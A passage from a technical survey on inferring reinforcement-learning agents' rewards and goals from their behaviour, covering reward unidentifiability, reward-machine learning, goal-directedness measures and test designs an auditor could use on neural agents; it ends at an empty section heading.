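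Adding a constant to the reward leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged only if the agent receives the constant forever. In the three-cell corridor, adding 1 to the reward for every move would make the agent avoid the coin, because it stops receiving the extra reward once it takes the coin.

Amin and Singh use the term "experimental unidentifiability" for cases where two reward functions agree in the environments tested so far but would lead to different behaviour in another. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is slightly rewarding too and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. With a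 discount factor of 0.8, for example, y must then be worth at least 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21 times as much as x.

An experimenter who could set the dynamics freely could recover the whole reward function this way, up to scale and a constant. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states. In each other state s, the agent then chooses between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. The α at which the agent switches gives the reward of s. One experiment can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. When Amin and Singh used a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5 even with the best method they tried, although the largest reward was only 10.

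This result assumes that the agent knows each new environment's dynamics and plans optimally. A driver on unfamiliar terrain may come close to this. A trained network usually gets no description of the new dynamics and applies the policy it learned in training, so its behaviour in a rearranged maze reflects its planning ability as well as its reward.

### What a complete policy settles

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which rewards remain possible given unlimited data from a single environment. Their reward functions can depend on the state, the action and the next state. This adds a source of ambiguity they call S′-redistribution, in which the rewards for different next states change but their average, weighted by the transition probabilities, stays the same. Rewards for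 impossible transitions can take any value.

| What the observer knows in full | Reward functions that remain |
|---|---|
| The Q-function | all that differ by redistribution |
| A noisily optimal policy, with the amount of noise known | all that differ by redistribution and potential shaping |
| Every optimal action in every state | all that make the same actions optimal |

The noisy policies in the table come in two standard types. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The larger β is, the fewer mistakes the agent makes. A maximum-entropy agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

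A noisy agent reveals more about its reward than a perfect one. An agent that always presses RIGHT in the three-cell corridor shows that RIGHT is better but not by how much. A program that gave 10 for the coin and 1 for entering cell 2 would explain its behaviour as well as the coin reward does. A Boltzmann-rational agent with the coin reward and β = 10 would press RIGHT 71% of the time in cell 1 and 87% in cell 2. From these figures, an observer could calculate that RIGHT is better by 0.09 in cell 1 and 0.19 in cell 2. Under the other program the margin is 1 in both cells, so the two percentages would be equal.

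Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that all reward functions that fit a noisily optimal policy rank every possible policy in the same order, provided that the environment and discount factor stay the same. Those that fit an optimal policy agree on which policies are best but can rank the others very differently. This agreement assumes that the agent sometimes takes every action that ties for best. If it always takes the same one, as many trained agents do, the all-zero reward also fits, because it makes every policy optimal.

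Recordings of an agent rule out fewer rewards than its policy does, because the reward can vary widely in states that the agent could reach but never visits. For example, recordings of the ten-cell corridor agent fit both the coin reward and the cell-10 reward. An auditor who can query the network can tell the two apart by placing the coin behind the agent.

### A small change in the dynamics

Redistribution doesn't affect the agent's behaviour in training but can change it a great deal afterwards. Suppose RIGHT fails in cell 1 of the short corridor 10% of the time, leaving the agent where it was. A reward program could add a bonus of K for each successful move and a penalty of 9K for each failure. On average this adds 0.9K − 0.1 × 9K = 0, so the policy is the same for every K. If the floor then wears down and the failure rate rises to 11%, the average becomes 0.89K − 0.11 × 9K = −0.1K. With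 K = 100, each press of RIGHT reduces the reward by 10 on average, far more than the coin is worth, so the agent stays in cell 1 permanently.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general form of this. For any choice of average rewards for the actions whose dynamics have changed, some reward function has those averages in the new environment and still fits the original policy. Skalse and Abate also measure the distance between reward functions, which is 0 when they rank all policies alike and 1 when they differ as much as possible. However small the change in dynamics, some of the reward functions that fit the original policy are the maximum distance apart.

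The same holds for a change of discount factor, unless the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes. In the three-cell corridor, the shaped program's bonus of 9 for entering cell 2 balances the later penalty only when γ = 0.9. A planner using this program with γ = 0.85 would walk to cell 2, turn back and repeat this forever, because the loop has a return of 1.80 and taking the coin has a return of only 1.35. With the plain coin program, it would still take the coin.

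These worst-case results rule out a guarantee based on the policy alone, but they do not show that a recovered reward usually fails to transfer. Few people would write a program whose bonus and penalty happen to cancel at a failure rate of 10%.

### Reward machines: a case where recovery is provable

A weaker aim is to find a reward that produces the same policy in the same environment, and proofs are possible even for tasks with several stages. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) gives a method for reward machines. Its running example is a 4-by-4 grid divided into rooms A, B, C and D, which the agent has to visit in that order. The agent occasionally slips into a neighbouring cell.

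The reward machine for this task has four nodes, one for each room that could be next. It reads the label of every cell the agent enters and moves to a new node when the label is the one it was waiting for. The agent knows the current node and acts on it. An observer sees only the cells and their labels, so Shehab and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour by a prefix tree policy:

π(a | s, σ) = the probability of action a in cell s after the label sequence σ

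Two reward machines are policy-equivalent if their optimal agents have the same prefix tree policy. No one observing behaviour in the environment could tell such machines apart, so the method aims only to find a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

It relies on one simple inference. Suppose the agent is in room A. After the sequence A, it needs B next. After the sequence ABA, it has already been to B, has slipped or wandered back, and needs C. If its action probabilities in some cell of room A differ between the two histories, the machine must be in different nodes, since the cell is the same. The method works as follows:

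1. Collect all pairs of label sequences after which the agent acts differently in the same cell.
2. Look for a machine with one node in which no such pair ends in the same node.
3. If there is none, add a node and try again.
4. Once a machine fits, use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find the rewards for its transitions.

Steps 2 and 3 are a satisfiability (SAT) problem, the task of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions. Each variable is true if a given label leads from one given node to another. The conditions require every node to have exactly one successor for each label, and every pair from step 1 to end in different nodes. An optional condition says that repeating a label changes nothing, so that AAAB counts as AB. In the patrol task, this option cut the number of pairs from 168,341 to 7,264.

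Shehab and colleagues prove that the sequences never need to be longer than |S| × u², where |S| is the number of cells and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. If the true machine and a candidate run side by side, the cell and the two current nodes can form at most |S| × u² combinations. Any longer sequence repeats a combination, and cutting out the loop in between leaves the end point unchanged. So if a candidate is wrong, some pair of sequences within this length will reveal it.

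For the patrol task, the bound is 16 × 4² = 256, but sequences of up to six labels were enough. The solver found six machines, and each was the true machine with its nodes renamed.

A block-stacking task shows the limits of policy-equivalence. The robot had to build configuration a and then b without passing through a forbidden configuration d. Success brought a reward of 1 at every later step, while passing through d brought 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases nothing the robot did next could change its reward, so it acted at random, and its behaviour looked the same after success as after breaking the rule. Limited to four nodes, the solver found more than 1,000 machines that fitted the behaviour. The smallest had three nodes, one fewer than the true machine.

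### Could an auditor use this on a neural agent?

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, and some suit a neural agent better than a person or an animal:

| Assumption | Could an auditor meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent's exact action probabilities after every label sequence up to the required length | In small environments, by querying the network |
| A known label for every state | Only by choosing the labels, and an event without a label cannot appear in the machine |
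| An upper limit on the number of nodes | Yes, by guessing high, which makes the required sequences longer |
| A finite set of states, with known dynamics and discount factor | In small simulators |
| Optimal behaviour for reward plus an entropy bonus | Not in general, since training only approximates it |

Exact probabilities create a problem when the network has memory, because almost any two histories will lead to slightly different outputs, if only in the fifth decimal place. Applied literally, step 1 would treat almost every pair of histories as different, and the machine would need a node for almost every history. The auditor therefore has to decide how large a difference counts. The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), allows for errors in estimated probabilities, and its examples include a robotic arm and data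 from experiments with mice. However, more data reduces those statistical errors but not the small differences in the network's own outputs. A network without memory has the opposite problem. It acts the same in a given state whatever came before, so the method returns a machine with a single node.

The labels are the most worrying requirement, because they limit the recovered goal in the same way as the list of events in Zhou and Li's programs. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement. Its solver works out which cells share a label while it builds the machine, and the same bound on length holds. In one task, a robot carried items from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a four-cell danger zone. The method correctly separated these three areas from the rest of the grid, though a person still has to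 look at each group of cells and name it.

Without labels there are far more histories to compare. In the patrol task, paths of up to nine cells produced 414 million pairs and took up almost 25 gigabytes. To reduce this number, the algorithm samples the remaining candidate machines and looks for two paths that end in the same node according to half of the sample and in different nodes according to the other half. It then checks how the agent acts after each path. If the agent acts differently, that rules out about half of the candidates. This method needed 292,000 pairs and half the computing time, and with the larger of two sample sizes it reached the correct answer in 96.6% of 30 trials. An auditor could choose queries to a network in the same way. The method still needs a finite set of states, so it cannot yet handle an agent that sees images.

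Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens eventually or always, is another way to write down a goal with several stages. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) search for the shortest formula that is true of one set of trained policies and false of another. On a slippery 8-by-8 grid with holes, they compared agents trained to reach a campsite without falling in with agents trained only to reach it. The search returned P>0.76[G ¬h], which means that the agent has a probability above 0.76 of never entering a hole. The formula leaves out the campsite because both groups were trained to reach it. In another task, agents had to visit campsite a and then b. The formula that separated good policies from poor ones required visits to both campsites but didn't specify the order. Because such a formula describes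 how two groups of agents differ, it depends as much on the comparison group as on the agent under audit. That could be useful if the comparison group consisted of agents known to pursue the intended goal.

### What the choice of language decides

All these methods leave fewer candidate rewards by restricting the kinds of reward they allow. Skalse and colleagues show the simplest case, in which a reward may depend on the state and action but not on the next state. This rules out redistribution, including the bonus and penalty that cancel. But the restriction helps only if the true objective doesn't depend on the next state, which the agent's behaviour does not establish.

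The restriction also doesn't remove every problem. In an environment without randomness, the state and action determine the next state, so potential shaping is still fully possible. The second program for the three-cell corridor could give a reward of 9 for pressing RIGHT in cell 1 instead of for entering cell 2. This makes no difference in training. If someone then swapped the two buttons, an agent optimising this version would press RIGHT against the wall forever, receiving 9 each time.

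A restricted language can also make an auditor confident in a wrong answer when the behaviour fits several rewards. Two auditors might have the same recordings of the ten-cell corridor agent, but one allows only rewards for standing in a particular cell and the other allows only rewards for touching a particular object. If the coin is the only object, the first auditor gets cell 10 and the second gets the coin. Each finds a single program that explains every action, but at least one of them excluded the true objective by choosing that language.

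An auditor can sometimes tell from the data that a language is too small. If the SAT solver finds no machine within the permitted number of nodes, then that limit or one of the other assumptions is wrong. In the corridor, the auditors get no such warning, because both languages contain a program that fits. They would have to compare their programs, find a state in which the programs lead to different actions, such as one with the agent in cell 5 and the coin in cell 4, and query the agent in that state.

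## When a rule and a goal describe the same agent

Policy programs and reward programs come from different methods, but a few lines of code can turn either kind into the other. Every agent can therefore be described by both a rule and a goal, and finding one description is no evidence against the other. An auditor needs a further reason to prefer the goal description, for example that it is shorter, predicts better or matches something inside the agent.

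### A thermostat written both ways

A thermostat reads the room temperature in whole degrees and either heats or stays off. As a policy program, it is one line:

```
rule(temp):
    return HEAT if temp < 20 else OFF
```

To turn the rule into a reward, pay 1 for the action that the rule would choose and 0 for any other:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), otherwise 0

```
rule_reward(temp, action):
    return 1 if action == rule(temp) else 0

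greedy_planner(reward, temp):
    return the action with the largest reward(temp, action)
```

At 18 degrees, HEAT gets a reward of 1 and OFF gets 0, so the greedy planner chooses HEAT, as the rule does. The same wrapper works for any policy program, including a tree with thousands of nodes, because it only calls `rule`.

The planner has to be greedy if an episode can end. In the ten-cell corridor, R_π gives a reward of 1 for every press of RIGHT, so a planner that looked further ahead would move back and forth between cells 8 and 9 instead of taking the coin and ending the episode, just as it would under the reward for cells above 5.

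The opposite translation needs a reward, the dynamics and a planner. Suppose that heating raises the temperature by two degrees per step and that the room otherwise cools by one:

```
comfort_reward(temp):
    return -abs(temp - 20)

next_temp(temp, action):
    return temp + 2 if action == HEAT else temp - 1

goal_policy(temp):
    return the action with the largest
           comfort_reward(next_temp(temp, action))
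```

At 19 degrees, HEAT leads to 21 (a reward of −1) and OFF leads to 18 (−2), so the program chooses HEAT. At 20 degrees, HEAT leads to 22 (−2) and OFF leads to 19 (−1), so it chooses OFF. `goal_policy` is itself a policy program, since it takes a temperature and returns an action. To get a version without the goal, a programmer can run it at every temperature and record its actions. The resulting table has HEAT up to 19 degrees and OFF from 20, which can be shortened to the original rule.

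Both reward programs lead to the same actions, which would differ only if the room or the heater changed. But `comfort_reward` specifies a temperature the room should have, whereas `rule_reward` contains only the rule.

### Which description is shorter?

Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x, a quantity known as Kolmogorov complexity. The two translations give two inequalities:

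K(greedy planner, R_π) ≤ K(π) + c₁

K(π) ≤ K(planner, R, dynamics) + c₂

The constants c₁ and c₂ are the lengths of the wrapping code, which is the same for every agent. So the shortest combination of planner, reward and dynamics is always about as long as the shortest policy program.

Despite this apparent contradiction, the old claim that a reward is the more succinct description still holds, because its supporters, such as Abbeel and Ng, count only the length of the reward. If the planner and the dynamics are already given, a reward can be far shorter than the policy it produces.

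*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of weights, while its goal, to win at Go, takes a few words. But the goal alone does not reproduce the network's moves, because a perfect planner with the same goal would play better. An exact description also needs a planner that makes the network's mistakes, and specifying that planner takes up most of the length saved by stating the goal.

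### Why simplicity does not pick out the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest decomposition of a policy, as Occam's razor suggests, still fails. They consider a machine that infers a human's preferences in order to act on them, and they assume it has perfect evidence, meaning it knows the human's action in every possible state.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first result is a "no free lunch" theorem, the usual name for a proof that no method can succeed without assumptions. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function, and watching for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows the whole policy. They also adapt an earlier theorem to show that, whatever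 a machine does on the human's behalf, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

They then construct three decompositions that fit any policy π and explain nothing:

| Planner | Reward | As an account of the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns π | 0 everywhere | It has no goal, only a habit |
| Greedy | R_π | Its goal is to do exactly what it does |
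| Anti-greedy (takes the action with the lowest reward) | −R_π | Its goal is to do the opposite, and it fails every time |

These degenerate pairs are also nearly as short as the shortest planner-reward pair that produces π. A program can run that shortest pair to get π, then wrap π in one of the three ways above. Each step adds a short piece of code, so the degenerate pair is longer than the shortest pair by at most a small constant.

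The same reasoning gives every sensible decomposition an opposite twin. For a planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of its input first, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The thermostat can also be modeled with a reward of `abs(temp - 20)`, which is highest when the room is far from 20 degrees, and a planner that always picks the worst action. This version heats and switches off at the same temperatures as the original. Its program differs by only a couple of minus signs, so a preference for short programs cannot distinguish a reward from its negative.

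None of this yet implies that the razor ranks a degenerate pair above the true one. That requires the sensible pair to be clearly longer than the minimum, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove. A sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. Cultures and individuals also disagree about what is rational, so the account must include choices that the behaviour does not settle. And nobody has found a simple procedure for getting from behaviour to preferences, despite a very long search.

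| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner | Proved |
| The three degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length | Proved for languages that express the wrapping steps briefly |
| A pair and its sign-flipped twin have similar lengths | Proved on the same condition |
| The pair that a sensible person would choose is well above the minimum | Conjectured |

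The condition on languages is needed because someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. How to define a reasonable language is an open problem.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not make the razor work either. A measure that also counts computing time would not penalise the planner that ignores its reward, because that planner runs the rule only once. `rule_reward` runs the rule once for every available action, but a planner allowed to read the reward's source code could avoid this by finding the rule there and running it directly. Penalising only the reward's length favours the reward of 0, and penalising only the planner's length favours the greedy planner. Requiring the reward and planner to have similar lengths excludes all three pairs, but it allows mixtures that treat some states in one way and the rest in another.

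### What changes when the agent is a neural network

The proofs apply to any agent, human or not, that takes a fixed action in each state, such as a network that always takes its most probable action.

The conjecture is harder to apply here, because the argument for it depends on human biases. Describing an agent that plays the corridor perfectly takes only the coin reward and an exact planner, with no list of biases, and that pair may well be close to the simplest possible. Simplicity then cannot distinguish between the coin reward, its negative and R_π, which is no more useful to an auditor than a wrong answer. A large network with many systematic errors is more like the human case.

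An auditor also infers a reward for a different purpose than a machine that serves a human. The machine will pursue the inferred reward with its own, better planner, so a flipped sign would be disastrous. The auditor wants to predict the agent, and every pair of planner and reward that reproduces the agent's complete policy predicts the same actions. Even the thermostat's twin is harmless if its reward is kept with its planner. Mistakes begin when someone reads the reward program alone and imagines what a competent agent would do with it, as most people would.

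The biggest change is that an auditor can inspect how the agent decides. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate why this helps with an invented poker game. Alice holds a full house, and only four tens would beat her. That hand is unlikely, but Bob has been betting as if he has it. Alice calls. She may want money and be judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be judging by his confidence. These rewards are exact opposites, yet both explain the call. If her decision procedure computes her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it computes the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she wants to flatter him.

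This works only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents that chance. A network's activations aren't labeled, so an auditor has to find out by experiment what they represent, as Mini and colleagues did with their maze network.

An auditor can learn from the training history which reward shaped the network and which features of the environment always occurred together, such as the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. But this doesn't settle the choice between a pair and its sign-flipped twin. Training reinforces actions, and the two produce the same actions, so both would have earned the same training reward.

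Armstrong and Mindermann propose solving this by adding "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely, or what counts as approximately rational, that cannot be learned from observing behaviour. They infer that people must share many of these assumptions, since people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree, but they do not list them.

Researchers who study neural agents rely on such assumptions, often without saying so. When Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view upside down and it got stuck, they called this a failure of capability. The behaviour is equally consistent with a reward for getting stuck whenever the view is inverted. Hardly anyone would accept that reading, because it conflicts with their beliefs about what agents plausibly want. An auditor can at least state these beliefs openly, and can sometimes test them, for example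 by measuring an agent's competence separately from its goal.

So far we have assumed that the agent's beliefs about its environment are correct. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, drop this assumption and let the observer choose the agent's supposed beliefs as well as its goal. They prove that every deterministic policy is then the single best policy for some combination of the two. In the simplest such combination, the agent believes that any action other than the one its policy prescribes would make success permanently impossible. This is R_π with the reward for following the rule replaced by a belief about the world. McGregor and colleagues call the result a kind of no-go theorem for recognising agents by whether their behaviour is optimal for something, but they add that such a belief would rarely, if ever, be a useful explanation of a real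 agent.

### Agents against devices

Even if a goal description always exists, an observer can still ask whether it predicts better than a rule. Orseau and colleagues give a way to calculate this. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This doesn't help with a falling stone, because a wish to reach the ground does not explain why the path is a parabola. They place the thermostat "on the knife edge", since its rule and its goal are about equally simple.

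Their method compares two families of explanation. A "device" maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" has a goal and mostly takes the best action for it. Each family is a mixture, a weighted average of the predictions of all its members:

M_d = Σ over devices d of w_d · P(actions | observations, d)

M_g = Σ over goals u of w_u · P(actions | observations, u)

If both families are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

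P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

The test used a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and the experimenters steered a triangle through it however they chose. A device could react only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With four moves and six kinds of cell, it could face 24 situations, which allows 4²⁴ (about 3 × 10¹⁴) deterministic rules. An agent had one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon, and made errors at an unknown rate.

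The results are negative log-likelihoods, −ln M_d and −ln M_g, so lower is better. If one family's result is lower by x, that family assigned the behaviour eˣ times the probability that the other did.

| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
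| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

A device's score depends on how many situations it has to learn. The first time a situation occurs, the device mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the same move keeps following, its probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, and so on. If the circle is a loop of four cells, 25 steps cover each of the four situations six or seven times, and the total is about 18.1, close to the reported figure. The agent mixture scores 37.48 because circling suits none of the balloons. Guessing every move at random would score 34.7.

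For an agent that always takes the only best move, the score is ln 4 for the choice among four goals plus ln(T + 1) for the unknown error rate, where T is the number of steps. For 30 steps, the score is 4.8. Each step with two equally good moves adds ln 2, or about 0.7. The triangle that went straight to a balloon was about 940 times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture.

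The formula is limited because it has to divide all the probability between the two families. For the random walk, it gives "device" 92%, even though pure guessing would score 138.6, which beats both families.

### How the lists decide the verdict

One of the team's own results shows how much the classification depends on what each family contains. In a further run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The device mixture scored 64.49, lower than the 92.14 for an agent mixture with a single fixed goal, so the triangle was classified as a device. When the team let agents occasionally switch goals, the agent mixture scored 30.30, and the triangle was classified as an agent for the same moves.

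Adding R_π to the goal list can also reverse the verdict on circling. Suppose someone adds the reward R_π of each of the 4²⁴ deterministic rules and gives every goal equal weight. If the circle covers four situations, one in 256 of these goals rewards the right move in all of them. For such a goal, the 25 steps contain no errors and have a probability of 1/26. The agent mixture then scores at most ln 256 + ln 26, or about 8.8, against 18.01 for the device. The odds would be about 10,000 to 1 in favor of the circling triangle being an agent. Orseau and colleagues avoid this because their list contains only balloons. They do note that an observer might be tempted to say the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls, a goal also missing from the list.

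The device family is just as restrictive. Its members cannot detect a distant balloon, so they can head for one only by luck. If they could sense the balloon's direction, "move towards the balloon" would be a short rule in open ground, and it would rival the goal as a description almost as closely as the rule does for the thermostat.

An auditor's choices would matter in the same way. If the goal list contained only "reach the coin", a CoinRun agent that ran past displaced coins would look more like a device, even though the right conclusion is that the list didn't include the agent's goal.

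A universal prior seems to offer a way out, since it admits every computable device and gives a device that takes ℓ bits to describe a weight of 2^−ℓ. But some of those devices consist of a planner and a goal. If it takes c bits to write an interpreter that runs any agent as a device, then

M_d ≥ 2^−c · M_g, and so P(agent | behaviour) ≤ 1 / (1 + 2^−c)

With the short lists, each further purposeful step could add to the evidence for an agent, but with the universal prior the evidence can never exceed c bits, however long the observer watches. If c were 10, the probability of an agent could not rise above 0.999. A real interpreter would be longer, which would raise the limit, but the limit would still depend on the programming language and not on the system under study. If the goal list also includes every computable reward, R_π limits the evidence for a device in the same way. Both limits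 are the length inequalities expressed as probabilities.

Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior, which also penalizes computing time. A device that plans internally is then penalized for the time it spends planning. Agents have no such penalty on their planning, so almost everything might now look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose doubling the penalty on the length of a goal, a choice that also affects whether a system is classified as an agent or a device.

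### Later measures, and how they deal with R_π

Later researchers scored how goal-directed a policy is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. Any such score has to exclude R_π somehow, or every policy would get the maximum score.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do it by restricting what a goal may refer to. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a reward U, it asks how much better than chance the policy's actions can be predicted by assuming noisy pursuit of U:

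MEG(π, U) = max over β of the expected sum of [ ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1 / number of actions) ]

π_β is a policy that favours actions with a higher return under U, and β sets how strongly. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. With the best β, π_β predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so its score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese gets the maximum score, 0.69, and so does one that always moves away, because β can be negative. This is the sign-flipped twin again, and MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative score.

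They acknowledge that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if U can refer to the policy's own actions, and they recommend rewards that refer only to states. This does exclude some empty goals, such as that of a system that endlessly circles four cells clockwise. For clockwise to be strictly better from the first cell, the second cell would have to be worth more than the fourth, but from the third cell, the fourth would have to be worth more than the second. No reward on cells can satisfy both conditions, so the system scores below the maximum.

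The MEG score depends on where the agent spends its time. Two policies that differ only in their first move can lead to different parts of the environment and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that MEG can be misleadingly low if nobody measured what the agent was pursuing.

Another way to exclude R_π is to charge for its length. Vanessa Kosoy's definition, as Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, present it, is roughly

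g(π) = max over goals U of [ length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as π on U − length of U ]

The full version also counts the length of the agent's model of the world. R_π scores about zero because it is as long as the policy it rewards. The thermostat also scores close to zero because its rule and its goal have similar lengths. A network that plays Go well would score highly if every policy of that strength needs a long program. The definition captures what people usually mean when they say that a goal explains behaviour, but nobody can compute it because it requires a search over all goals and all policies.

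Xu and Rivera use a score that is easier to compute. They generate some policies at random and others by solving for randomly drawn rewards, then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier assigns probability p that a policy came from a reward, the policy's score is p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 9. They also draw sparse rewards, which are nonzero in only a few states. R_π is nonzero in every state, so it would rarely turn up among them.

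In random environments with ten states, policies that came from a reward were less likely to stay in one place and kept more options open. But the classifiers could not reliably separate sparse rewards from ordinary random ones in these environments, and that is the comparison that would count against R_π. In a simulated taxi task, the team altered trained policies by randomly replacing actions that left the taxi where it was. The classifier rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals, so it had probably learned to detect movement.

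They also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, applying the training signal either to every token (a word or part of a word) or to only a few. A classifier using the models' activations could distinguish the two kinds of training, even on a second set of problems. This result concerns how a model was trained and doesn't establish whether the model pursues a goal.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the goal as given and asks how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue it:

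goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

Suppose a model stacks blocks into a tower 25 centimetres high. Random stacking would reach 10 centimetres, and the model's separately measured skills would allow 30. Its goal-directedness is then (25 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 0.75. Measuring the skills separately constrains the planner in a way that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer cannot. But the method requires a specified task, so it can show that a model isn't fully using its skills on that task without showing what else it might be pursuing.

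*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that none of these scores measures a property of the agent. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and more specific versions of these goals would fit its behavior too. On this view, a score describes how well a model fits a system and depends on who chose the model. The criticism applies to MEG and to the devices and agents of Orseau and colleagues, whose results do change with the list of goals. The paper's evidence against looking inside networks is weaker. In its experiment, up to 1,000 small networks were each trained on one of two tasks, and a classifier could not identify the task from a network's raw weights. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so this result is little evidence against methods that read activations. In September 2026, Levine's *Math for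 AI safety* still listed precise, measurable definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the useful contributions mathematicians could make.

Arghal and colleagues report the old ambiguity in a modern network. Some of the grids they gave their language model contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Three decompositions fit these figures. The model may have a reward for the goal square and a small one for keys. It may have a reward only for the goal square and a planner that is easily diverted. Or its planning may rely on a false assumption that the key is needed.

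Counting more moves in the same grids would not distinguish between the three explanations. However, the team's probes could decode both the map and several planned moves, and the model's actions broadly agreed with what the probes decoded. If the decoded plan led through the key's square from the start, simple distraction would be less likely. The team would still have to find out whether the model represented the key as useful or went for it regardless.

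## What each program predicts when the environment changes

Programs that fit an agent's training behaviour equally well can lead to different actions in other environments. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for two goals that produce the same behaviour in training but not outside it. The ten-cell corridor has this ambiguity because the coin was always in cell 10. An auditor can resolve much of it by moving the coin in one test and changing what the buttons do in another.

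### Moving the coin and swapping the buttons

In test A, the agent starts in cell 7 and the coin is in cell 4. The policy program "always RIGHT" predicts RIGHT. With the coin reward and γ = 0.9, the planner picks LEFT, because LEFT is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 with the coin three steps away, while RIGHT adds two steps and is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. With the cell-10 reward, the two values are swapped because cell 10 is three steps to the right, so the planner picks RIGHT.

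In test B, the coin is back in cell 10 and the agent starts in cell 5, but the buttons are swapped, so LEFT moves the agent right and RIGHT moves it left. The policy program still predicts RIGHT. Under either reward, LEFT is now worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and RIGHT 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, so the planner picks LEFT.

| Program | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Always RIGHT | RIGHT | RIGHT |
| Reach cell 10 | RIGHT | LEFT |
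| Reach the coin | LEFT | LEFT |

Each program makes a different pair of predictions, so the auditor needs both tests. The coin's position in test A also matters, because if the coin were in cell 9, all three programs would predict RIGHT and the agent would walk onto the coin whatever its goal was.

### An agent that doesn't know about the swap

The calculation for test B gave the planner the new dynamics. An agent that has a goal but doesn't know about the swap will plan with the old dynamics and press RIGHT. If its goal is cell 10, it gives the same answers as "always RIGHT". If its goal is the coin, it presses LEFT in test A and RIGHT in test B, a pair that isn't in the table. To predict an agent's behaviour from its goal, an auditor therefore also needs to know what the agent believes about its environment. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* likewise notes that an agent's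 own model of the world helps to show which decisions look best to it.

Test B is useless in this form for a network without memory. The network's input is the pair (5, 10), as in training, so it must press RIGHT as it did then. It will keep pressing RIGHT until it reaches cell 1, and even after the wall there stops it.

The agent needs either a visible sign of the swap or time to discover it. If the sign is a lamp that lights up when the buttons are swapped, the agent must already have learned what the lamp means. To discover the swap over time, for example by noticing that RIGHT has just moved it left, the agent must have memory and have learned to use it. Resuming training with the coin reward would not be a substitute, because even an agent that had only ever followed the rule "always RIGHT" would learn to press LEFT, and the auditor would then be testing a different agent.

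### What the two tests leave open

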